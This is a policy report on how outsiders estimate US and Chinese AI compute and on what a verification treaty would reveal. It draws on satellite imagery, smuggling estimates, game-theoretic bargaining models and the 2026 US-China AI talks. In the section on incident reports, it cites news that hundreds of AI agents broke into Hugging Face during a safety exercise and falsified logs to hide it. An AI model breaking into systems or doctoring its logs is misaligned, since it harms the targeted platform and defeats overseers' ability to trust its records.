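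Most estimates are less exact. Epoch AI expects its figure for the power available to a site's computers to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time, so a site listed at 500 MW probably has between about 360 and 700 MW. Its analysts first put Microsoft's Wisconsin data centre at 1.5 GW, unrealistic for a building of its size, because they had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. They also struggle with Amazon's standard buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

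The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis does similar work with satellite images but sells its results to companies. A government could also buy them.

Satellite images can expose exaggerated claims. Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2, his company's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, had reached one gigawatt. According to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, an image that Epoch's researchers published showed only about 350 MW of cooling. Musk's claim lasted only days, compared with more than two years for Khrushchev's boast about mass-producing missiles.

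### Turning megawatts into chips

Colossus 2 also shows how much an estimate depends on the type of chip. Epoch AI compares sites in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. In August, its *Colossus 2* (2026) put the power of the site's computing equipment at 946 MW.

Suppose an analyst knew only that figure and assumed the site was full of H100s. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kW, or 1.275 kW per chip. Epoch adds 14% for other computing equipment, which brings the total to about 1.45 kW. The estimate is then

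946,000 kW ÷ 1.45 kW ≈ 650,000 H100s.

In fact the site uses newer chips. Before selling shares to the public, SpaceX had to file a description of its business, which gave the numbers. The first cluster had about 110,000 GB200 processors and used 210 MW, and the second had 110,000 GB300 processors and used 220 MW. A further expansion was to add at least 220,000 GB300s and more than 400 MW. That makes 440,000 chips and 830 MW, and Epoch's extra 14% accounts for the total of 946 MW, or 2.15 kW per chip. In Epoch's figures each of these chips is as fast as about 2.53 H100s, so the site has

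440,000 × 2.53 ≈ 1.11 million H100-equivalents.

The same power supply would support far less computing with Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia uses 170 MW to provide as much computing power as 81,000 H100 chips.

| Type of chip | H100-equivalents per megawatt | Compute at 946 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend, as at Horinger | 480 | 450,000 |
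| Nvidia H100 | 690 | 650,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 and GB300 | 1,180 | 1.11 million |

An analyst who knew the power exactly but not which chips were inside could therefore be wrong by a factor of 2.5. If the power figure could also be wrong by a factor of 1.4 either way, the possible values would range from about 320,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate for Colossus 2 is much better only because the owner disclosed what it had bought.

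Even with the filing, outsiders disagree about how many chips the site has. Cleanview, which tracks power projects, puts the number at roughly 550,000 GB200 and GB300 chips, a quarter more than the 440,000 behind Epoch's August estimate. The figures also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, second to an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 MW. By the end of the month, Epoch AI had raised its figures for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100-equivalents and moved it into first place.

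A rival could use the August figure to estimate the largest training run the site could support. At 40% utilisation, 1.11 million H100-equivalents would deliver about 6.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, or 11 times as much as the 100,000-chip cluster in the sample declaration would at the same arithmetic precision. But SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the programming-software company Cursor were all using Colossus 2, and an image of the roof can't show how they divided the chips or whether any of them was training a model.

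### How much compute each country has

Analysts use satellite images to find individual sites and sales records to estimate totals. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes estimates of AI chip sales based on earnings reports, company disclosures and the work of financial analysts. Epoch AI uses these estimates to judge what share of the world's chips it has located. On 6 November 2026, the data centres it had located held about 45% of global AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. The figure for the end of March was 26%, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, which analysed an earlier version of the data. Outsiders therefore have a fair idea of how many chips exist but don't know where about half of them are.

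Analysts estimate each country's share of AI compute by combining customs records with domestic production figures. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* cites an Epoch figure of around 11% for China, measured by electrical power instead of computing speed.

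For an earlier survey, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues searched company announcements, rankings and news reports for AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025.

| Pilz and colleagues' data, March 2025 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the compute they found | About 75% | About 15% |
| H100-equivalents | 850,000 | 110,000 |
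| Peak speed (FLOP per second) | 9.1 × 10²⁰ | 1.9 × 10²⁰ |
| Estimated coverage | 10–20% | 10–20% |

The American lead in this table is 7.7 to 1 in H100-equivalents but 4.8 to 1 in FLOP per second. This is probably because the first measure uses each chip's fastest low-precision mode, which some Chinese systems lack. A government that wanted to look further ahead or further behind could choose the unit that suited it.

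Low coverage makes the true ratio even more uncertain. If Pilz and colleagues found 20% of American compute and only 10% of Chinese compute, the real totals were 4.25 million and 1.1 million H100-equivalents, a ratio of about four to one. If those percentages were swapped, the ratio was about 15 to one. They think their country shares are roughly representative, based on comparisons with other data, but warn that a single new system could change the results considerably.

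They found some kinds of chip much more easily than others. Their data includes 20% to 37% of the H100s and H200s that Nvidia had made, but less than 4% of Google's own AI chips and about 2% of the chips Nvidia designed for sale in China. Among companies, it covers 43% of Meta's estimated stock, 3% of ByteDance's and none of Tencent's or Apple's. In a chart based on Epoch's data, the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds. It left China out of a second chart, on planned clusters, because it had too little information.

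China also publishes its own figures, but they are hard to use. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports a national target for 2025 of 300 exaflops (3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second) of 32-bit computing. An H100 can do about 6.7 × 10¹³ such operations per second in ordinary use and nearly 5 × 10¹⁴ in a less precise mode meant for AI. The target could therefore equal 4.5 million H100s or 600,000, depending on the mode, and it may also include ordinary processors.

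### Smuggled chips

Smuggling adds more uncertainty to China's total than to America's. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates in two ways how many chips reached China in breach of American export controls. The first estimate adds up alleged diversions from indictments and press investigations, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. In one case, a Singaporean cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's checks found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites. The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each one handles.

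The first method gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the second about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. The analysts assume that somewhere between 10% and 80% of it has been detected.

By the same figures, the chips that China imported legally or made itself came to roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips bring the total to about 1.9 million, though it could be as low as 1.5 million or as high as 2.8 million even if the estimate of legal chips is exactly right. Washington would therefore learn a good deal from an accurate Chinese declaration. But making a declaration would be awkward for Beijing, which would have to either admit to the smuggled chips or leave them out and risk exposure.

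Trade statistics provide another clue. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with smuggling through Malaysia but doesn't prove it, and customs officials could stop publishing the figures.

### Watching Chinese data centres

Chinese sites are harder to study than American ones, but analysts can still learn a lot about them. At Horinger, Epoch AI used streaks of colour left by moving fans on satellite images, and water vapour above the cooling towers, to judge that buildings were in use. Cars parked outside one building also suggested that it was in use. According to a local government notice, another building passed its completion checks around 23 September 2026, so Epoch AI expects it to open in December.

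They know less about the chips. They infer that Horinger uses two types of Huawei Ascend processor. For the building still under construction, they assume that 76% of the space will be in use, which is the reported rate for the surrounding district. It is also unclear who owns the chips at a 221 MW site in Ulanqab, another city in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) says only that they possibly belong to ByteDance.

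Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that three of the 86 sites in Epoch's database were Chinese in September, and that this reflects what open sources can verify, not where companies are building. The largest American sites are therefore easy to compare with each other, but nobody can be sure that Horinger, which has about 7% of the compute Colossus 2 had in August, is typical of the best China can do.

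Journalists sometimes learn of plans that satellites can't show. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in September that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia to serve customers, with no current plan to train models on them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript describing the company's computing equipment in unusual detail. But a government can't count on such leaks, and it has to consider that someone may have released them to mislead.

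### What released models reveal

Outsiders can also compare the two countries' models directly. They give many models the same tests, combine the scores, and measure how long one country's models take to match the other's best score. Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, were four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

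These figures measure different gaps, although they look consistent. The two comparisons overlap because many of the strongest open models are Chinese. But a closed Chinese model could narrow the first gap without affecting the second, and an open American model could do the reverse.

Both estimates are also about a year old, and a lag in months doesn't directly measure a difference in ability. If progress in American models in general has sped up as much as METR found it had for Anthropic's, a seven-month lag now represents nearly twice as large a difference in test scores as before.

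Public tests mostly cover subjects such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge. An analyst has to guess from those results how well a model would perform in a cyberattack if its safeguards were removed, or how well a military version works.

A rival can learn much more about capability from released models than from a chip count. Anyone can test a downloaded Chinese model for as long as they like, and a Chinese laboratory can usually find a way to test the American models on sale. A treaty requiring pass-or-fail tests of models already on the market would therefore reveal little new to either side about general ability.

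### What stays hidden

A laboratory's best model may not be public yet, so release dates can misstate the gap between laboratories. Suppose an American laboratory finishes a model in January and releases it in May, while a Chinese laboratory finishes an equally good one in November and releases it in December. The releases are seven months apart, but the American laboratory is ten months ahead. Its lead would be less than seven months if the Chinese laboratory had held its model back for longer than the American one did. Such delays are realistic, since OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after training it.

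Rivals also can't see how efficiently a laboratory trains its models, unless it publishes the details. DeepSeek did so for its V3 model, which uses 37 billion weights for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token, so the run needed roughly

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That total, spread over the 2.8 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported, averages about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, which is a third of the chip's peak speed at 16 bits or a sixth at 8 bits. DeepSeek has in effect published the utilisation figure that a treaty might require. The developers of the leading American models publish neither the number of weights nor the amount of training data, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation for those models.

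So the two countries tend to keep different things secret. Chinese developers publish more about their models, and American companies more about their buildings.

Differences in efficiency could greatly change what the national compute totals mean. If the United States has seven times as much compute as China but Chinese developers need half as much for the same result, the effective American lead is 3.5 to one. If American developers need half as much instead, the lead is 14 to one. Outsiders can narrow this range by studying released models, but they learn about an improvement only after a laboratory releases a model that uses it.

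It is also hard to tell who is using the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks ownership and cautions that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and they rent out much of it. A ranking of owners would miss Anthropic's access to the two largest known data centres, Colossus 2 and Amazon's site in New Carlisle. Anthropic owns neither site and uses only part of Colossus 2.

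Chinese companies can also legally rent many chips in other countries, and Epoch's estimate of smuggling leaves these out. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs something like a rule requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, because it can't otherwise know how China uses its computing power.

Military projects are even harder to identify. A defence ministry doesn't need to impress investors, and it can classify its permits and contracts. It could also rent space in a commercial data centre, where outsiders would see it as just another customer.

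Public trackers could miss an undeclared site large enough to break the treaty, especially if its cooling isn't visible. As the sample declaration showed, a cluster with the computing power of 100,000 H100s could train past 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. Matching that power would take only about 40,000 GB200 or GB300 chips and 85 MW. Epoch AI generally tracks sites that will reach about 100 MW, with a lower limit outside the United States, and says that smaller ones are harder to find. As new chips do more computing per megawatt, trackers would have to look for ever smaller buildings.

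### What states could do to hide more

Open sources work as well as they do partly because few owners have tried hard to hide from them. Owners could try harder if an agreement gave them a reason to, for example because a published estimate could trigger an inspection or tighter export controls.

China has reacted this way before. In the late 2010s and early 2020s, announcements of Chinese supercomputers often led to American sanctions on the organisations involved. China then released less information, and in 2022 it stopped submitting machines to the Top500, a public ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. Pilz and colleagues think the sanctions probably caused this secrecy. It did not end their coverage of Chinese compute, but that coverage was low from the start, at 10% to 20% throughout the period.

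Governments have several other ways to hide more:

- They could classify building permits and forbid local officials to announce completed sites.
- They could let companies leave chip numbers out of their financial filings.
- They could encourage designs with no visible cooling, or spread training over smaller sites.
- They could buy up or restrict commercial satellite images of their own territory.

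Each of these has a drawback. Companies that can't describe their data centres will find it harder to raise tens of billions of dollars. Epoch expects hidden cooling to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space. Training across many sites requires good links between them. Restricting American satellite companies would leave Chinese and European ones unrestricted. American courts and local governments would resist wholesale secrecy about projects that affect local air, water and electricity.

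Hiding the national total would be harder for the United States than for China. Nvidia and TSMC report their revenue to shareholders, so analysts could still estimate total sales even if every data centre were hidden. Other countries' customs records also provide some evidence of chip imports. As China replaces imports with Huawei's chips, those records will become less useful, and outsiders will depend more on estimates of what Huawei can make.

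Such estimates are currently fairly reassuring for Washington. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips quickly. Epoch estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026. It also calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia. An improvement in Chinese memory production could narrow the gap before outsiders noticed, but it would have to be very large to change who is ahead.

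An agreement could also forbid new concealment, as SALT I forbade hiding missile launchers from satellites. A similar rule might ban camouflage, unusual restrictions on permits, and cooling designs with no commercial purpose. It would preserve what each side can already see and reveal nothing new, though the parties might argue about whether a company had chosen a design for commercial reasons or to hide something.

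### What a treaty would add

Whether verification would cost little depends on which facts it revealed.

| Disclosure | What it would add about the United States | What it would add about China |
|---|---|---|
| Location and power of the largest sites | Very little | Some |
| National total of chips | Little | A good deal, mainly because of smuggling |
| Types of chip at each site | Little at the largest sites, more at others | A lot |
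| A full list of sites | A lot | A lot |
| Who used the chips, and for what | A lot | A lot |
| Compute used to train released models | A lot for closed models | Little where developers publish the details |
| General ability of released models | Little | Little |
| Ability of unreleased models | A lot | A lot |

The claim that secrecy has already gone is most convincing for America's biggest data centres. A treaty requiring the United States to declare the location and power of its 20 largest would mainly confirm what anyone can read online. Negotiators probably don't need elaborate equipment to hide such facts, and could save it for the entries in the table where a declaration would reveal a lot that isn't already public.

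Those entries include the ones that matter most for catching a secret run. Inspectors would need a full list of sites and some account of what the chips did. Outsiders have found about half the world's AI compute, mostly at the largest sites, so public knowledge is weakest where a cheat would be most likely to hide. Inspectors would therefore still need a declaration, and a complete one could still do harm by revealing information that isn't public.

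But a fact can be new to a rival without changing its view of who is ahead. If the United States listed every small data centre, China would learn many new locations, which might be useful for sabotage or theft. Its estimate of total American compute probably wouldn't change much, because sales figures already give a fair idea of it. A Chinese list would change Washington's estimate of Chinese compute more. The sealed totals and random checks that engineers propose would therefore conceal more about China's compute than about America's. American laboratories would benefit more from rules that kept unreleased models and training methods out of the results.

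A declaration could also matter politically even if its contents surprised no one, as Israel's silence about its nuclear weapons suggests. A minister in Beijing can dismiss an American institute's estimate that China has a tenth of the world's AI compute more easily than the same figure in a declaration China has signed. An American administration would also find it harder to ignore a Chinese total that was twice the figure it had given Congress if China had declared that total itself.

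## Whether the leader or the follower loses more by being measured

If both countries declared their chips, the United States would learn more than China would, because so much about American data centres is already public. But the side that reveals more doesn't necessarily lose more, because the loss also depends on what its rival can do with the information and on what the agreement then allows each side to build.

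A leader that agrees to be measured shows its rival how much it would take to catch up. President Trump gave the leader's view on 26 September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He put the American lead at a year or more and said some people put it at two years.

A follower that reveals its shortages has less to offer in negotiations. If the agreement then fixes each side's position, the follower may have given up its chance to catch up.

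### How the kind of limit changes the answer

Suppose the leader can do a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the follower can do one of 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and both figures double every nine months. The follower is then two doublings, or 18 months, behind.

| Limit | What the leader gives up | What the follower gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Equal ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP | Its lead in run size, within 18 months | Little, except proof of how far below the ceiling it starts |
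| Freeze at present levels | The chance to extend its lead | The chance to catch up |
| Notice of runs of 10²⁷ FLOP or more | Warning of every such run it makes | Nothing for 18 months, though its silence shows that it is behind |
| Incident reports | Hints of what its unreleased systems can do | The same, probably later |

The leader loses most from an equal ceiling set at its own level, and the follower loses most from a freeze. A higher ceiling would hurt the leader less at first. If the negotiators chose 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the leader would reach the ceiling after 18 months and the follower after 36, so the lead would last 36 months instead of the 18 it would last with a ceiling at the leader's current level. A freeze would also need a baseline, so the follower would have to prove its low starting figure before it got anything in return.

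Incident reports reveal the least about who is ahead because they have no size threshold, but they can still reveal something. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Anyone who read about the attack learned something about what those agents could do. The leader will probably have such accidents first and so have more to report.

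The size of a lead does not determine how long it will last. A follower can stay 18 months behind for ten years if both sides advance at the same pace. A leader that expects to keep its lead can safely refuse measurement, while one that expects to lose it will get better terms by agreeing now than by waiting. The follower has the opposite incentive. If it is catching up, it would prefer to be measured in three years, when its figures will look better.

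### Sharing technology in return for restraint

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a draft that they label preliminary, ask whether a leader could persuade a follower to stop racing by giving it technology. Their model has two states, each with a stock of AI discoveries, and the leader has a few more than the follower. A period runs as follows:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1.
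2. A state that does research may make a discovery. It may also cause an accident that harms both states.
3. A discovery by the state in front may turn out to be transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. The winner then gains, and the loser pays, in every later period.
4. If the race continues, the leader can give the follower some of the discoveries it lacks.

Each ordinary discovery also yields a steady benefit. A state gets all of that benefit if it alone has the discovery, and half if both states have it.

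Under the bargain, the follower does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower one of its older ones, so the gap stays the same. The leader keeps the final breakthrough for itself. If either state breaks the deal, they race from then on. If both keep it, the leader is certain to finish first, the follower gets tested technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents.

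In Stafford and Trager's main example, research produces a discovery 40% of the time, and a discovery that breaks new ground has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. Winning has a payoff of 1 per period and losing has a payoff of -4. The values below follow from these assumptions and exclude what each state already earns from its existing discoveries.

| Gap in discoveries | Leader: share / keep and race | Follower: hold back / race | Is there a deal? |
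|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.8 / 23.7 | −2.4 / 1.7 | No, the follower races |
| 2 | 26.8 / 26.0 | −2.4 / −4.7 | Yes |
| 3 | 26.8 / 27.3 | −2.4 / −8.2 | No, the leader stops sharing |

A leader that keeps a discovery to itself gains about 8.6 over time, which justifies restarting the race when its rival is three discoveries behind but not when the rival is close. The follower, by contrast, races when the gap is one, because it has a good chance of overtaking. When the gap is two, it accepts a bargain that locks it in behind but gives it something in return. It still expects to lose overall, but less than it would by racing.

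The result depends on how bad losing is and how much harm accidents cause. If the loser is worse off by only 1 per period, the leader prefers to race whatever the gap, because the loss from being overtaken is too small to deter it. The example also assumes that each state doing research causes expected accident harm of 0.25 to both states per period. If that figure rises to about 0.45, the leader will share no matter how far ahead it is, and the bargain works at any gap of two or more.

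Both states in the model know the gap, but real governments may not. Suppose the gap is two, but the leader thinks it is three and the follower thinks it is one. Each would turn down a bargain that would suit them both, and a measurement they both trusted would make that bargain possible. If the gap were three and both believed it was two, the same measurement would make the bargain fail.

The United States and China could plausibly be making the first of these mistakes. Trump's estimate of the lead is well above the seven-month average that Epoch AI found for released models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by VOA, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. But Stafford and Trager leave open how to measure the discoveries in their model, and nobody knows how to convert months of lead into them. They suggest a practical rule under which the leader could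 hand over all its research up to a certain date.

If the follower can do research in secret, the bargain fails in some cases but survives in others. For example, it survives when the breakthrough is far off or accidents would do serious damage, because secret research then isn't worth the expense and the risk of exposure. If the follower can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can hand one over at fixed intervals. That sometimes works, but a leader that has had bad luck may have nothing left to give, and the follower can't tell this from cheating.

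Paying the follower cash not to race can fail where sharing technology would succeed. The leader's advantage grows while the follower is idle, so the leader eventually has no reason to keep paying. A follower that foresees this will start racing before the payments stop, or refuse the deal at the outset. Sharing technology keeps the follower close enough to remain a threat, which makes the leader's promise believable.

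### The nuclear precedent

Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966 Washington and Moscow had agreed on its core. Many states without the bomb objected to a permanent division between those that had it and those that didn't. According to a 1958 American estimate, several of the objectors could have built a bomb within a decade. The superpowers then added a duty to share civilian nuclear technology, and the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968.

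About 40 countries have been able to build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that American security guarantees also held some states back, and that one historian, Dane Swango, rejects the idea that the treaty was a technology bargain. In the research they cite, states that receive civilian nuclear help seem more likely to seek weapons, but states that sign the treaty seem less likely to start a weapons programme.

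The precedent of states giving up nuclear weapons applies better when the follower is far behind the leader than it does to China and the United States. Most of those states had no serious prospect of matching the superpowers, and some had a superpower to protect them. China has neither of these reasons to settle for second place.

One part of the bargain already exists in a weak form. The leader in the model hands over its older discoveries, and Trump said on 20 November that he wanted only "older chips" sold to China, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports. But Washington has not asked for restraint in AI development in exchange. Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC the same day that Chinese buyers were ordering few of the Nvidia H200s they could get with a licence, The Straits Times reports. He attributed this to China's effort to build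 its own chips. If he is right, offering older chips would not secure much restraint.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to exchange

In talks on AI in New York on 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed to the Chinese Vice Premier, He Lifeng, a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent said that "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the world's two leading AI powers was very important, according to Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). Six days later Trump said he was "not looking to open it up". The two statements are compatible if Bessent meant openness about accidents and Trump meant opening up the technology itself.

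In a fact sheet on Xi's visit, the White House announced that the two countries would hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and open a channel for reporting incidents (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China's foreign ministry described the outcome in almost the same words, but wrote "AI" where the White House wrote "SI", for super intelligence (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). The fact sheet does not define an incident, and Berkowitz notes that it is unclear what a notice would contain.

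Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on a common threshold for telling each other. He thinks the channel will last only if it protects sensitive information. A notice could describe the damage and confirm that nobody intended it, while leaving out the model's name and test scores. That would help one government assure the other that a runaway agent was not a deliberate attack, a problem the researcher Christopher LaRoche raises in The Straits Times' preview.

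In a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share their best practices for testing advanced models before release. A testing method reveals much less about which side is ahead than a test result does. Neither government has announced any item that includes chip numbers, training runs or scores, so the dialogue as described would measure neither side.

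UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed the next round for 27 November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ reports that he gave no details of what these would be or when they would apply. In a Caixin opinion article on 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The UDN and Caixin articles came out before the planned date, so they can't show whether the round took place or what it achieved.

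### What each government says it wants

The United States is willing to discuss AI risk but refuses to slow down. Trump said in September that China wanted to stop American progress and that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reports. The fact sheet commits Washington to exchanging views and opening a channel, but not to any limit on AI.

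Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to the Xinhua account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Beijing also objects to exclusion. Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of humanity and criticised closed, exclusive circles when asked about an AI declaration that the United States had reportedly signed with nine other countries. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the tighter American chip rules of 16 November.

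A commentary in Chinese state media, Qianlong's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), expresses hope that the dialogue will bring shared experience, joint assessments and fewer misjudgements. It also calls for a transparent and predictable environment, but one for joint research and industry. In these statements, China asks for access without offering restraint, and Washington offers neither restraint nor its best technology. Stafford and Trager's bargain would require each side to make a concession it has not yet made.

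China's commerce ministry says the September AI talks took place under the US-China trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). That could make disclosure riskier for the follower, because any Chinese admission of a chip shortage would go to the American officials negotiating trade with China.

The leader's confidence may have made the talks possible. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in The Straits Times' preview that Trump's belief in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve them. But Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The confidence that makes a leader willing to talk can also make concessions seem unnecessary.

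### Would China use a treaty to catch up?

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that the leader would lose far more from an agreement. They think China wants one for two reasons. China is behind in advanced models and the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. They say it also intends to cheat. American courts and agencies would hold American companies to the treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it.

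They add that a cheat gains knowledge as well as weapons. In their account, arms treaties limited what the United States could learn about the covered weapons, while a rival that broke the rules kept learning. Under an AI treaty, a state that secretly trained a forbidden model would learn what such models can do and how to defend against them, while a state that complied would not. The Soviet Union's secret weapons work while bound by the Biological Weapons Convention supports this part of the argument.

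Their evidence about Chinese intentions is thinner. They cite China's conduct under trade agreements, Germany's record under the Treaty of Versailles, and the Soviet Union's record. But the Soviet Union destroyed its intermediate-range missiles under inspection, and American officials were confident that Russia had stayed close to New START's limits even after it stopped sending data. How well the other side could check seems to partly explain why states have kept some agreements and broken others.

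Being behind also doesn't always give a state a reason to cheat. Under the equal ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, the follower in the earlier example could catch up legally within 18 months. It would be tempted to cheat only once it reached the ceiling, or if the agreement kept it in second place. This supports Dodge and Hochberg's claim that a ceiling would help China, but weakens their claim that China would break it from the start.

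They consider verification almost impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and because inspectors can't police computing time, weights or talent. According to a footnote, Claude largely wrote the section containing this claim, using ideas from a conversation it had with one of the authors. The claim is too broad, since inspectors can count chips and large clusters are hard to hide. It also fits badly with their own proposal that Washington deny China hardware, cloud access and talent as widely as possible, including "the chips already in the wild". They admit that today's export controls leak, but a government that could trace chips well enough to enforce that policy could also verify much of an agreement to limit them.

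Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that Western control of the key inputs, such as chipmaking tools, has a half-life of five to ten years. They take this as a reason to tighten controls, but it could equally be a reason to bargain while the controls still give Washington something to trade. The right conclusion depends partly on how dangerous the race is for both sides, which Dodge and Hochberg say little about. In Stafford and Trager's model, greater shared harm persuades a leader to make a deal with a distant rival.

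The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has proposed that the two governments use the dialogue to prepare verification measures. That could suit both sides even if they disagreed about a treaty. Engineers from the two countries could test network taps or sealed computers on an ordinary cluster that neither country's leading laboratories use, and neither side would have to declare anything about its own clusters. The tests would not require the leader to slow down or the follower to show its weakness. Each side would still learn something about the other's skill at detecting and defeating such equipment, so each might keep its best specialists at home.
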